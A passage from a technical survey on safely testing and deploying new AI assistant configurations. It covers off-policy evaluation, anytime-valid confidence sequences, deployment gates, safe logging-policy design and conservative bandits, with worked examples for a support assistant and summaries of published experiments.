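The gambler chooses the bets λ₁ and λ₂ using only earlier records, and keeps them small enough that the wealth can't become negative. If v is the true value, both bets are fair, because w averages 1 and wr averages v. The probability that wealth from fair bets ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ, by Ville's inequality. With δ = 0.05, the operator can therefore reject every v for which the gambler's wealth has ever reached 20 times its starting value. The remaining values form the confidence sequence.

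Any betting strategy gives a valid confidence sequence, but a good one rejects wrong values sooner. The bet on w − 1 wins nothing on average, but it helps by offsetting chance variation in the number of matched rounds, the same variation that self-normalising removes. In tests on 1,000 simulated sequences of 100,000 records, the version with this bet had an error rate close to the stated 5%, while the version without it was more conservative than necessary.

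For a deployment gate, the gambler bets on the difference between the candidate and the logging policy, replacing wr − v with wr − r − v. The candidate goes live if the bets reject every difference below zero, and the operator discards the candidate if they reject every difference above zero. Otherwise, the current policy keeps collecting data. For the support assistant with 5% of requests going to the new model, a gambler who knew the best bets in advance would typically need about 7,500 requests at δ = 0.05, while the comparable figure for SEA's gate is 22,000. A real gambler would need more than 7,500 because it has to learn how to bet.

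Karampatziakis and colleagues tested the gate on images of handwritten digits. The logging policy was a simple classifier that picked a random digit 10% of the time, so every digit had a propensity of at least 1%. The candidate was a more flexible classifier whose accuracy was about 17 points higher. They averaged five runs with δ = 0.01:

| Method | Samples until the candidate was clearly better | Samples handled by the candidate |
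|---|---|---|
| Gate using the log | 657 | 0 |
| A/B test with a confidence sequence | 440 | 220 |

The gate needed about 50% more samples than the A/B test but no live trials of the candidate. The A/B test would have used the candidate 220 times even if it had been the worse classifier.

Based on the reported figures, the random digits lowered the logging policy's accuracy from about 84% to 77%, so exploration accounts for part of the 17-point gap. A gap this large is also easy to detect. The number of records needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a five-point gap would take about twelve times as many.

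*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) removed several other restrictions. Its confidence sequences allow the logging policy to change in response to earlier results, as it does in SEA after each deployment. They can also use a reward model, as in the doubly robust estimate, and remain valid even if the model is poor.

Their method also doesn't need a known limit on the weights, which matters when a few requests have very small propensities. If the operator sends a candidate 5% of most requests but only 0.1% of refund requests, the limit b rises from 20 to 1,000. The range term for 10,000 records grows from 0.017 to 0.86, which makes the empirical Bernstein bound useless even if refunds are rare. The newer sequences depend on the variation in the data instead of this worst case. Waudby-Smith and colleagues obtained much narrower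 intervals than the 2015 method in simulations at a fixed sample size, although they don't present this as a thorough comparison.

Three conditions remain:

- The log must still have support for the candidate's choices. This rules out logs from UCB and its conservative versions, which pick one option with certainty in each round.
- Earlier choices must not affect which requests arrive later. A support assistant can violate this condition, because a customer whose problem wasn't solved may write again.
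- The simplest sequences assume that the candidate's value stays constant. Waudby-Smith and colleagues showed such a sequence failing after a sudden change, and provided others that track the average value so far. That average can still look good for some time after the candidate has become worse.

### Options that the log doesn't contain

A gate that relies only on logged outcomes works poorly for a completely new option. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in recommender systems, where new items keep arriving.

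The first method, Safe OPG, trains a policy on one half of the log and uses the other half to compute a lower bound on the policy's value. This bound must exceed a threshold, set at 95% of the logging policy's value. Whenever the bound is too low, training pulls the policy more strongly toward logged choices that earned a reward. The method also caps large weights, which shrinks the range term. Since rewards aren't negative, capping can only lower the estimate, so the lower bound remains valid.

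Training is adjusted after each of 10,000 steps using the result from the second half of the log, so that half is not a fully independent check. The dependence is much weaker than in SEA, but the formal guarantee assumes no dependence.

Kiyohara and colleagues ran a simulation based on movie ratings, in which the logging policy could recommend 800 movies and another 200 were new. They tested seven logging policies, from poor to nearly optimal, with 30 runs each. Ordinary off-policy learning with a reward model failed to meet the 95% threshold in 83 of the 210 runs, a version with more pessimistic predictions failed in 47, and Safe OPG failed in none.

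Another test used a gate without a margin, which compared only the estimated values of each learned policy and the logging policy. Among policies from ordinary off-policy learning, the direct method approved every one that was worse than the logging policy, and the doubly robust estimate approved 72% of them. Reward models overestimated the new movies, and the log had no outcomes that could correct those estimates. IPS approved only 10% of the bad policies but rejected 78% of the good ones.

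Safe OPG avoids this error with a very cautious lower bound, which treats every new option as worth nothing, however long the log is. A policy can therefore give new options at most 5% of its choices unless it improves on the baseline with old options. In the simulation, Safe OPG gave new movies at least 10% of its recommendations in only 30 of 210 runs. With the worst logging policy, it earned 4% more than that policy, while ordinary off-policy learning earned 42% more.

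The second method, DEPSUE, spreads learning over several deployments and carries forward any performance above the threshold. Suppose the support assistant's threshold is 76% and the first new policy solves 84% of requests. The second then needs a lower bound of only 68%, because the two would still average 76%. In the movie simulation with the worst logging policy, five deployments raised the gain from 4% to 25%. New movies received at least 10% of recommendations in 103 of 210 runs, but there were five violations.

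In another experiment, the policy assigned labels to Wikipedia articles, and 2,000 of 10,000 labels were new. The table gives the average reward relative to the logging policy and the share of choices that went to new labels. The last column counts violations of the 95% threshold, including runs with a third, medium-quality logging policy:

| Method | Poor logging policy | Nearly optimal logging policy | Violations in 90 runs |
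|---|---|---|---|
| Random new label 5% of the time | 99%, 5.0% new | 98%, 5.0% new | 0 |
| One deployment (Safe OPG) | 109%, 9.1% new | 104%, 1.1% new | 0 |
| Two deployments | 106%, 10.0% new | 103%, 1.1% new | 0 |
| Five deployments | 103%, 10.8% new | 97%, 2.4% new | 2 |

Kiyohara and colleagues write that DEPSUE satisfies the constraint "perfectly" here, but their results include the two violations. Unlike in the movie simulation with the worst logging policy, more deployments reduced the reward here while increasing the use of new options. Additional deployments are therefore worthwhile mainly when the current policy is poor or trying new options is valuable in itself.

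One likely reason for the violations is that DEPSUE adds up the measured rewards of earlier deployments without a margin for chance. With five deployments, each measurement also uses only a fifth as much data. The rule also gives every deployment the same weight, however many requests it handles. If the 84% policy handles 1,000 requests and a 68% policy then handles 10,000, the surplus is 80 solved requests and the later shortfall is 800. An operator should therefore weight each deployment by the number of requests it handles.

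### Judging a policy or judging a round

A deployment gate checks a whole policy before release, while the budget rule in Conservative UCB checks each choice. If a gate wrongly releases a policy that solves 70% of requests instead of 80%, and nobody checks again for 10,000 requests, the operator loses 1,000 solved requests. A working budget rule with α = 0.05 would limit the loss to 400 by giving that policy at most 4,000 requests.

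Budget rules can also start without any evidence. Conservative UCB can first try an unknown option after 19 baseline requests, whereas a gate that relies on logged outcomes can't approve the option until somebody has tried it. But a gate can reject a bad policy before any customer sees it, if the logging policy sometimes makes the same choices. A gate also suits a team that releases fixed versions and doesn't want its system to change with every request.

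SEA's gate is slow partly because it requires proof that the candidate is at least as good as the current policy. A budget rule with α = 0.05 allows a small loss, and a gate can do the same. If the operator knows that the baseline solves 80% of requests and sets the threshold at 76%, the new model needs about 5,900 requests to pass instead of 22,000, with 5% of traffic in both cases. Given enough data, a policy that solves 77% could then also pass, so the operator would have to accept that in advance.

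## Collecting informative logs without falling below the baseline

A baseline that always uses the same configuration gives every other configuration a propensity of 0, so even a million logged requests won't show how customers react to the alternatives. If the support assistant instead sends a random 1% of requests to the new model and records that probability, 10,000 requests will include about 100 outcomes for the new model. The standard error of its solve rate is then about 3.6 percentage points.

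The requests sent to the new model have to be chosen at random. If staff picked 100 easy requests for it, the log would show only how it handles easy requests. Weighting couldn't correct this, because hard requests would have had no chance of reaching the new model.

The operator's problem is to choose logging probabilities p(a) that make later estimates as accurate as possible, subject to

Σ p(a)μ(a) ≥ (1 − α) · Σ π₀(a)μ(a)

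Here π₀(a) is the probability that the baseline chooses option a. Unlike a conservative bandit's policy, the logging policy stays fixed during data collection. The operator sets it without knowing the alternatives' means, so the inequality has to hold for every possible set of means.

### How much randomisation a given α allows

Suppose there are only two options, the baseline at 80% and the new model, which receives a random share p of requests. If the operator is sure that the new model solves at least a fraction L of requests, the constraint with α = 0.05 is

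0.80·(1 − p) + L·p ≥ 0.76, so p ≤ 0.04 / (0.80 − L)

| Solve rate the new model is sure to reach | Largest random share | Trials in 10,000 requests | Standard error of its solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 500 | 1.6 points |
| 40% | 10% | 1,000 | 1.1 points |
| 60% | 20% | 2,000 | 0.8 points |
| 70% | 40% | 4,000 | 0.6 points |
| 76% | no limit | | |

The standard errors use the new model's true rate of 85%. With no prior knowledge, the allowed share equals α. Halving α halves the number of trials and makes the standard error about 41% larger. Earlier live trials can supply the lower limit L, but scores from re-execution can only suggest a value for it.

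### Water-filling

With more options, the operator also has to decide how to divide the random share among them. A common practice is to follow the baseline 95% of the time and otherwise choose uniformly among all options. Zhu and Kveton (2021) showed in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* that this usually collects less information than is possible with the same α.

They treat the choice as a problem of optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with where to take measurements. They minimise the largest value of 1/p(a), where p(a) is the probability that the logging policy chooses option a. This value is roughly proportional to the variance of the estimate for the option with the least data. Minimising it makes the smallest logging probability as large as possible, so without a safety constraint the solution is to choose every option with equal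 probability.

If the operator knows nothing about the rewards, the constraint requires p(a) ≥ (1 − α)π₀(a) for every option, because that option might be the only one that ever earns anything. Water-filling finds the best probabilities in two steps:

1. It multiplies every baseline probability by 1 − α, which frees a total of α.
2. It gives the freed probability to the option with the smallest share until that option draws level with the next smallest, then raises both together, and so on until nothing is left.

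In their example, the baseline chooses three options with probabilities 10%, 30% and 60%, and α is 0.2. The first step reduces these to 8%, 24% and 48%, which frees 20 percentage points. Raising the smallest share to 24% uses 16 of them, and the other 4 raise both smaller shares to 26%, giving 26%, 26% and 48%. The best safe mixture of the baseline with uniform choice gives 20.5%, 31.5% and 48%, so the rarest option gets about a fifth less data than it would at 26%.

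Water-filling has no such advantage when the baseline always makes the same choice. The support assistant's best design sends 95% of requests to the baseline and 1.25% to each of the four alternatives, as in the cautious A/B test described earlier. A mixture with uniform choice can match this if the operator sets its weight correctly. The common version randomizes 5% of requests, but a fifth of those go back to the baseline, which leaves 100 trials per alternative instead of 125.

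Prior knowledge helps much more. Suppose earlier evidence shows that the new model and the prompt solve at least 70% of requests, the router at least 50% and the agent setting at least 30%. If each alternative gets a share p of requests, the largest possible loss is p × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5) = p. The constraint allows a loss of 0.04, so each alternative can have 4% of requests, or 400 trials. With intervals for every option, Zhu and Kveton's problem becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

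They also prove an error bound that holds for all policies at once, but it is far too loose for a log of this size. For the support assistant without prior knowledge, the bound is about 15, although a solve rate can't exceed 1. The bound supports the choice of criterion but is little help in predicting the accuracy an operator will get.

The experiments tested SafeOD, a version for many options with features, in which data on one option also help estimate the others. In 50 simulated problems with 100 options, four features and α = 0.1, SafeOD satisfied the constraint and gave narrower confidence intervals than mixing. Policies learned from its data were also closer to the best option. The unconstrained design was more informative but broke the constraint. On images of handwritten digits, meeting the constraint made SafeOD only slightly less informative than the unconstrained design. These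 tests used the common version of mixing, without the best weight, which probably made SafeOD's advantage look larger.

### Updating the design in phases

Zhu and Kveton also turned the design into a conservative learner called Safe Phased-Elimination. It starts with all alternatives and a target precision of ½, which it halves in each phase:

1. It computes the safe design for the remaining options, using confidence intervals from the previous phase.
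2. It runs each option for a fixed number of rounds in one block, starting with the baseline, so that the budget is full before any trial.
3. It drops every alternative whose average is below the best one by at least twice the target precision.

The learner never formally removes the baseline, but the design assigns it no more rounds once the lower bounds of all remaining alternatives are above the floor.

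Safe Phased-Elimination satisfies the conservative constraint with high probability, and its regret is of the same order as Conservative UCB's, up to logarithmic factors. It changes configuration only about K·log T times in T rounds, whereas Conservative UCB may switch on every request. Safe Phased-Elimination therefore suits a team that can't update its routing in real time.

The evidence for it is purely theoretical, and the constants are large. For the support assistant with δ = 0.05, the first phase takes about 6,600 requests, of which each alternative gets 82. This phase can't realistically remove any alternative, because it would need solve rates to differ by 100 points. The second phase would need more than 20,000 requests. Running options in blocks also makes the log less useful for off-policy evaluation, since an alternative that runs only on Monday gets only Monday's requests.

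### Designing the log for one comparison

Water-filling prepares the log for any later question. An operator who already knows which candidate to compare with the baseline can do better, as Wan, Kveton and Song (2022) showed in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*. They minimise the variance of the estimated difference between the two policies. With IPS and n requests, that variance is

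(1/n) · [Σ (π(a) − π₀(a))² · (μ(a)² + σ(a)²) / p(a) − D²]

where π is the candidate policy, σ(a)² is the variance of option a's reward and D is the true difference. The operator knows neither μ nor σ in advance, so Wan and colleagues replace them with upper limits that are the same for all options. Without a safety constraint, the best logging probabilities are then proportional to the absolute difference between π(a) and π₀(a).

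In their example, the baseline chooses three options with probabilities 40%, 10% and 50%, and the candidate with 10%, 40% and 50%. Both policies use the third option equally often, so its reward cancels out of the comparison and trials of it are wasted. If all three options have the same mean, the formula gives these requirements for equal precision:

| Logging policy | Probabilities | Requests needed, relative to the best design |
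|---|---|---|
| Best design without a floor | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1 |
| Uniform choice | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.5 |
| Half baseline, half candidate | 25%, 25%, 50% | 2 |
| Candidate alone | 10%, 40%, 50% | 3.1 |
| Best design with α = 0.2 | 32%, 28%, 40% | 1.7 |
| 80% baseline, 20% candidate | 34%, 16%, 50% | 2.3 |

Running the candidate alone is the worst of these because the candidate rarely uses the first option, which the baseline uses often. It would also fall below the floor if the first option were the only good one.

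When the baseline and the candidate are single configurations, the best safe design is simply to give the candidate the whole random share. For the support assistant, this yields 500 trials of the new model instead of 125. The next table compares the designs over 10,000 requests, using the true solve rates:

| Design | Trials per tested alternative | Requests solved | Standard error for the new model |
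|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 0 | 8,000 | no estimate |
| Four alternatives, no prior knowledge | 125 | 7,930 | 3.2 points |
| Four alternatives, with the lower limits above | 400 | 7,770 | 1.8 points |
| New model only, no prior knowledge | 500 | 8,025 | 1.6 points |
| Uniform choice among all five | 2,000 | 6,860 | 0.8 points |

The new model's five-point lead is about three standard errors if it is the only alternative, but only one and a half if it shares the trials with three others. It therefore helps to rule out weak alternatives offline before collecting live data.

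Whether the estimator is IPS or a regression model, older logs can loosen the safety constraint by narrowing the range of possible rewards. They change the best allocation only with a regression model, because options that the old data already cover then need fewer new trials.

Wan and colleagues tested their design in simulation, averaging the results over 2,000 runs. With ten options and 500 rounds, it rarely fell below the floor, had a lower error than SafeOD or a mixture of baseline and candidate, and detected real improvements more often. An A/B test and uniform choice were slightly more accurate when the tolerated loss was very small, but they often broke the constraint. The simulation suited the method, though. Every option had the same noise, with a standard deviation of 3, and the means lay between 0 and 1, so replacing the unknown terms with a common limit was almost exact. It would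 be less exact for the support assistant, where rewards are 0 or 1 and the corresponding term is the solve rate, which ranges from 0.40 to 0.85 among the options.

### Reward during collection and precision afterwards

In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) study how the best logging policy depends on what the operator knows. They use IPS with rewards of 0 and 1 and impose no floor. The central trade-off is between logging options that the evaluated policy will choose and logging options that often succeed. Successes matter because each one gets a large IPS weight if its option is rare in the log.

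| What the operator knows | Best logging probabilities |
|---|---|
| Neither the policy nor the rewards | Equal for all options |
| The rewards only | Proportional to μ(a)/(c + μ(a)²), with c chosen so that they sum to 1 |
| The policy only | Those of the policy itself |
| The policy and the rewards | Proportional to π(a)·√μ(a) |
| The rewards and how likely each policy is | Proportional to √(average of π(a)²) · √μ(a) |

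The first three rows minimise the worst possible error, and the last two minimise the actual or average error. (Wan and colleagues print a similar rule for known rewards without the square root, but their variance formula gives a rule with it.) If the policy always makes the same choice for a given request, running it is the most informative way to estimate its value. Most AI configurations behave this way, so the reason not to run the one being evaluated is the safety constraint.

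When a policy randomises, a different design can estimate its value more precisely and earn more reward than running the policy itself. Suppose two options succeed 90% and 10% of the time, and the policy chooses them with probabilities 90% and 10%. The most precise design chooses the better option about 96% of the time. Its estimate has 24% lower variance than the estimate from running the policy, and it earns an average of 0.87 per round instead of 0.82.

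This double gain depends on counting successes. If the operator counts failures instead, the same reasoning favours options that often fail. The best design then uses the better option only 75% of the time and earns 0.70 per round, with the same variance. An operator should work out both versions before choosing one.

When the operator may need to evaluate any of several policies, each configuration's share of trials depends on the average of the squared probabilities those policies give it. If each policy uses a single configuration and solve rates are equal, a configuration that is four times as likely to need evaluation gets twice as many trials. If the support assistant's four alternatives are equally likely to need evaluation and the operator knows their solve rates, 500 trials would be split 144, 137, 121 and 98, close to 125 each.

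In practice the operator has only predictions of the rewards, and noisy predictions can make the design worse than running the policy directly. Douglas and colleagues recommend pulling each prediction toward the average for that context, with weight

w = 1 − Cov(prediction, reward) / Var(prediction)

The operator should calculate w on data that the prediction model hasn't seen. If the predictions are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and w is about 1, so every option gets the same prediction. In simulations, this correction often made the estimate more precise than one obtained by running the policy.

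All their evidence comes from theory and simulation, and the largest gains were with huge catalogues. With 10,000 options and a policy that chooses among the ten best, 1,000 records from a log focused on promising options gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 records from uniform choice. Uniform choice used one of those ten options only once in a thousand rounds on average. With five configurations, it would use each one in a fifth of the rounds, so the possible saving in records is much smaller.

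### What to record with each request

The IPS estimate that Douglas and colleagues study needs four pieces of information about each request:

- the context, as it was when the system made the choice
- the configuration that the system chose, including the versions of its model, prompt and tools
- the probability of that choice at that moment
- the reward, with the rule and the waiting time that determined it

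Storing the probabilities of all options is safer, because the operator can then check whether a later candidate's choices had any chance of appearing in the log. The random draw must depend only on the recorded context. If the router also uses a customer's subscription level and the log omits it, the operator can't tell whether a configuration did well or merely received easier customers.

The log should have separate fields for the configuration drawn and the configuration that answered, since these differ when the new model times out and the baseline answers instead. The recorded probability then correctly applies to the policy "try the new model and fall back on a timeout", which is also what the operator would deploy.

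An average share calculated afterwards can't replace the probability saved with each request. Suppose the new model's share of requests rises from 1% to 9% halfway through a week. Its average share is 5%, but no request had a 5% chance of going to it. If users asked different questions in the two halves of the week, weights based on the average would give a biased estimate.

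## Combining logged evidence with a conservative bandit

Conservative UCB, the budget rule described earlier, assigns every untried option a value of zero, so its first trials use a lot of the safety budget. An operator with a log can often rule out some alternatives before any live trial and give the others a lower bound above zero, so each trial uses less of that budget.

The combined procedure has five steps:

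1. Run every candidate on recorded requests, and estimate its solve rate from logged customer outcomes wherever the log contains them.
2. Discard every candidate whose upper bound is below the baseline's solve rate.
3. Compute a lower bound for each remaining candidate from the logged outcomes.
4. Start Conservative UCB with these lower bounds instead of zeros.
5. Update the bounds after every live trial, and revalue the budget.

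Scores from re-execution are good enough for screening but not for the lower bounds. If the operator wrongly discards a candidate, the operator only misses an improvement, but if a lower bound is too high, the assistant's performance can fall below the floor.

### The support assistant with a log

Suppose the support assistant has just handled 10,000 requests under the safe design from the previous section, which gave each alternative 125 random trials. The operator wants all eight bounds (an upper and a lower one for each alternative) to hold together with 95% probability, which requires a margin of about 14 points on either side. If every alternative performed exactly at its true rate in the log, the operator gets these results:

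| Alternative | Range from the log | Decision | Budget used per live trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 71–99% | keep | 0.05 |
| Rewritten prompt | 64–92% | keep | 0.12 |
| Router | 46–74% | discard | |
| Agent setting | 26–54% | discard | |

If the new model's lower bound is rounded down to 0.70, each trial counts as a shortfall of 0.76 − 0.70 = 0.06 solved requests. Two hundred trials then count as a shortfall of 12, which 300 baseline requests offset at 0.04 each. If the bound stayed at 0, the shortfall would be 152, and offsetting it would take 3,800 baseline requests.

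That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because live data would raise a bound that started at 0. If the new model solved 85% of its 200 live trials, Conservative UCB's lower bound would reach about 0.62 with the narrower intervals used earlier. With each trial valued at 0.62, the 200 trials need about 700 baseline requests, so the log saves about 400. Pooling live results with the log raises the logged bound above 0.70 after about 360 trials and above the floor of 0.76 after about 1,200, when further trials stop using any budget.

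Collecting this log meant solving about 70 fewer requests than running only the baseline would have, so the procedure best suits an operator who already has a log. The error probabilities also add up, so if the logged bounds and the live bounds can each fail with 5% probability, the combined guarantee holds with 90% probability.

### When the logged bound is too high

Now suppose the new model's true solve rate is 60%, although the log gave a lower bound of 70%. This can happen through bad luck or because the log is biased, which a later section covers. Each trial then loses 0.16 solved requests relative to the floor, but the ledger still records a loss of 0.06. After 200 trials, the true loss is 32 and the recorded loss is 12. The 300 baseline requests have added only 12, so the ledger shows zero while the assistant is 20 solved requests below the floor.

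Conservative UCB runs each trial as soon as the ledger allows it. Starting with the first, each trial puts the expected total another 0.10 below the floor.

Live results can correct the bound, but slowly. A betting confidence sequence would typically need about 130 trials to reject the claim "at least 70%", even with well-chosen bets. By then the assistant would be 13 solved requests below the floor and would need another 325 baseline requests to recover. Conservative UCB's intervals are wider and would take about 1,100 trials to reject the same claim. Conservative UCB would probably stop choosing the new model sooner, after about 270 trials, when the model's upper bound falls below the baseline's 80%.

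The software also has to be able to lower the bound. Many implementations keep the highest lower bound seen so far, which is sensible as long as all the bounds are valid. Here, that rule would keep the incorrect bound of 0.70 indefinitely. A safer rule drops the logged bound as soon as the live upper bound falls below it.

The operator can also subtract an allowance for bias in advance. An allowance of 10 points lowers the bound to 0.60, so 50 trials need 200 baseline requests. Without a log, they would need about 450 if the new model solved 85% of requests. For 200 trials, the allowance raises the requirement to 800, compared with 700 without a log, so the logged bound is useful only for the early trials.

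### When old data provably help

In *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, Cheung and Lyu (2024) worked out how biased a log can be and still help a bandit. Their bandit has no safety floor, so "help" means a better regret guarantee than plain UCB, which ignores the log.

Without outside knowledge about the bias, no method can have such an advantage safely. Cheung and Lyu prove this with two situations that produce identical logs. Option 1 looks slightly better than option 2 in the logs, but it is still better in only one of the situations. In the other, option 2 is now better. A learner that benefits from the log in the first situation must try option 2 so rarely that it can't recognize the second, where its regret is much higher than UCB's. More logged data would not help, because even an infinite log would be the same in both situations.

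The operator must therefore supply a limit V(a) on the difference between option a's logged and live mean rewards. Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, computes two upper bounds for each option. One uses only live results, and the other pools live and logged results and adds an allowance for bias, which is V(a) multiplied by the log's share of the pooled data. MIN-UCB uses the lower bound, so the log has no effect when the allowance raises the pooled bound above the live-only bound.

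The log helps with an inferior option a if

ω(a) < Δ(a), where ω(a) = V(a) + logged mean − live mean

and Δ(a) is the option's gap to the best one. In the regret bound, the logged trials then replace this many live trials:

(number of logged trials) × (1 − ω(a)/Δ(a))²

Cheung and Lyu also prove a nearly matching lower limit on regret, so the condition reflects the problem itself and not a weakness of MIN-UCB. For the support assistant with 125 logged trials per alternative, the formula gives:

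| Alternative | Gap to the best | No bias, V = 0 | Accurate log, V = 5 points | Log 5 points too high, V = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent setting | 45 points | 125 | 99 | 76 |
| Router | 25 points | 125 | 80 | 45 |
| Rewritten prompt | 7 points | 125 | 10 | 0 |

An imperfect log is still useful for ruling out bad options, but it is almost useless for distinguishing between options that perform similarly. This supports using the log to screen out the router and the agent setting, then using live trials to choose between the new model and the prompt.

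The direction of the bias also matters. If the log makes an inferior option look 5 points worse than it is, ω is 0 and all 125 logged trials count, because the error pushes the learner away from an option it should avoid anyway. Similarly, with a safety budget, an overly pessimistic log makes the learner use the baseline for some requests unnecessarily but doesn't endanger the floor.

In simulations with four options, MIN-UCB did well when V was small and about as well as plain UCB when V was large. Methods that always used the log did worse than plain UCB in some of these cases. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) develops a direction-aware measure of bias for rewards that depend on features of the request.

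V is hard to choose. Under the impossibility result, an operator who starts without a limit and tunes V on live results can't be sure of matching UCB in the worst case. Estimating V from past releases is more practical. If logged estimates for the last ten configurations were all within 4 points of their later live results, V = 5 points is a reasonable guess, though not a proven limit.

### Using logged results only when needed

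The simplest way to give a bandit a log is to feed it every record before the first live round. Banerjee, Sinclair and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Replay*, call this Full Start and propose an alternative that reads a record only when the learner asks for it:

1. The bandit algorithm picks an option.
2. If the log still has an unused result for that option, the algorithm learns from this result and picks again. No customer is involved.
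3. If the log has none left, the option handles the next live request.

In the earlier UCB example, the agent setting received about 70 of 10,000 requests and the router about 200. With 125 logged results for each, the learner would take all of its roughly 70 agent trials from the log and never run that setting live. The router would use all 125 of its logged results and need about 75 live trials.

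Banerjee and colleagues prove that Artificial Replay has exactly the same regret as Full Start if the underlying algorithm has a property called independence of irrelevant data, meaning that when the algorithm is about to choose an option, extra data on other options would not change its choice. Ordinary UCB qualifies after a small change that lets an option's upper bound fall but never rise. Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best, doesn't qualify, because new data on any option change these probabilities. In experiments that included real data on poaching, Artificial Replay still saved storage and computing time with Thompson sampling.

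An operator with 10,000 records has little need to save storage but may want to grade fewer of them. If people have to read a conversation to decide whether it solved the problem, Artificial Replay can request a grade only when the learner needs that result. The guarantee assumes that logged and live rewards have the same distribution, so it does not cover the biased log in the earlier example.

Starting from a log also matters when random early choices could harm users. *Steering Frozen LLMs* (2026) first trains a prompt selector on historical logs, because trying prompts from scratch could produce harmful answers. Before any live feedback, the paper measures how far this starting policy falls short of the best available prompt for each query.

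### Moving from caution to exploration

A learner can also derive its safe option from the log by picking the option with the highest lower confidence bound, a rule known as LCB. This rule tends to pick options with plenty of good data, so it rarely does much worse than the policy that produced the log. But it hardly explores, and it may never find an excellent option that is rare in the log.

Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, compared LCB with UCB when both start from a log. LCB has the better guarantees when the log covers the options unevenly and the live run is short relative to the log, while UCB does when the log covers all options equally or the live run is much longer. Operators often don't know how long a system will stay in use, so Sentenac and colleagues built an algorithm, OTO, that switches between the two.

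In each round, OTO checks an exploration budget modelled on conservative bandits. If the budget is positive, OTO runs UCB's choice. Otherwise, it runs LCB's choice. The budget is based on how rewards compare with a benchmark γ, which is the lower bound of LCB's first choice minus a small slack. Each round that runs LCB's choice therefore adds at least the slack to the budget.

For the support assistant's log of 9,500 baseline requests and 125 trials of each alternative, γ is about 75.7% with a slack of 1.5 points. The proof implies that, with 95% probability, OTO's average over the next 10,000 requests is at least γ, which is just below the 76% floor.

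This holds only at the end of the run. OTO counts the slack from all remaining rounds in advance, so it can lose about 153 solved requests at the very start. It could run 200 consecutive trials of a configuration that solved nothing and make up the loss later. The printed theorem gives its bound for every round, but the proof covers only the final one. Exploring early is an advantage for an operator with a yearly target, because it leaves more time to use the results, but OTO is unsuitable for an operator who needs the floor to hold every week.

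Sentenac and colleagues tested OTO on advertising data from 2014, in an experiment that also shows how misleading a log can be. They trained a model to predict clicks, used it to choose one of ten ads 30,000 times and recorded only the chosen ads. They then trained six new models on these records. On held-out records from the same log, all six predicted clicks better than the original model. On a fair sample of ads, all six were worse:

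| | Original model | New model with the best score on the log |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on the log | 0.666 | 0.566 |
| Prediction error on a fair sample | 0.394 | 0.640 |

Finally, bandit algorithms chose among the models in simulated live rounds. Choosing the model with the best score on the log earned less than the other methods in every scenario. LCB did best in the short runs of 3,000 rounds, and UCB did better than LCB in a long run of 300,000 rounds when a superior model was available. OTO came close to the better of the two each time.

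In *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026) extended OTO to options with features, using LCB's choice as the safe baseline. Their algorithm, LinOtO, doesn't borrow from future rounds. They prove a limit on how far the reward from LCB's first choice can fall below the average reward in the log, but the limit is small only when the log is large. With five features, it is 44 points for 10,000 logged rounds and 4 points for about a million.

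### Bounding the difference from the baseline

The examples so far assume that the operator knows the baseline's solve rate. When the operator doesn't know it, Conservative UCB compares a low estimate of the candidate with a high estimate of the baseline, which can be far too cautious.

Suppose a candidate is identical to the baseline and the data show only that their common solve rate is between 70% and 90%. A trial of the candidate adds 5% of that rate to the budget, which is at least 0.035. But the check computes 0.70 − 0.95 × 0.90 = −0.155, as if the trial would subtract from the budget, because it uses 70% for the candidate and 90% for the baseline even though the two rates are equal.

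*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, a single-author preprint from September 2026, avoids this mistake by bounding the difference directly. Its method, Reserve-C4B, uses the linear model from CLUCB. It subtracts 95% of the baseline's feature vector from the candidate's, then finds the lowest value the data allow for the resulting vector. Uncertainty shared by the candidate and baseline largely cancels.

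How much this helps depends on the features. If two configurations use the same model with slightly different prompts, and the features reflect this, they share most of the uncertainty. If each configuration has its own entry, they share none, and the margin for the support assistant's log would shrink by only about 9%.

Reserve-C4B also changes how the ledger treats past trials. Its simple version records a deduction for each trial and never revises it, so early trials keep their large deductions even if later data show they were harmless. Its refresh version re-certifies all past choices together after each round, using the current estimates, and keeps the higher of the old and new balances. If the linear model is correct, both versions satisfy the constraint in every round with high probability.

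In Reserve-C4B, logged data make the estimates more precise but add nothing to the starting balance, because evidence about an option doesn't justify allowing the learner a larger loss. If last month's assistant finished 300 solved requests above its floor, this month's balance still starts at zero unless the operator explicitly grants a reserve.

In the simulations, a learner had 20 historical observations and then 200 live rounds with 32 candidates each. The history covered either a variety of options or only the baseline. The table gives the share of rounds in which each method fell back on the baseline, and its reward relative to the baseline's, averaged over 256 runs with α = 0.05:

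| Method | Fallback, diverse history | Reward | Fallback, baseline-only history | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 88.2% | 1.008 | 94.1% | 1.001 |
| Separate bounds, past trials revalued | 81.6% | 1.012 | 83.8% | 1.003 |
| Reserve-C4B, fixed costs | 19.4% | 1.056 | 91.8% | 1.001 |
| Reserve-C4B, refreshed | 0.5% | 1.061 | 12.1% | 1.019 |
| No constraint | 0% | 1.061 | 0% | 1.027 |

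Directly bounding the difference removed most of the fallback when the history was diverse, but with a baseline-only history it hardly helped until the learner could revise old costs. Most operators start with a baseline-only history because their baseline always makes the same choice.

The simulated problem was easy, however. Even the worst possible candidate earned 91% of the baseline's reward, only 4 points below the floor. The unconstrained learner broke the constraint in 16.4% of runs with a baseline-only history, and the constrained learners never did. The rewards were exactly linear and didn't change over time, so the simulation doesn't test the method with a biased log or a wrong model. The author also used ChatGPT for parts of the analysis and code, which is another reason to wait for independent replication.

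### Checking the budget with other policies' data

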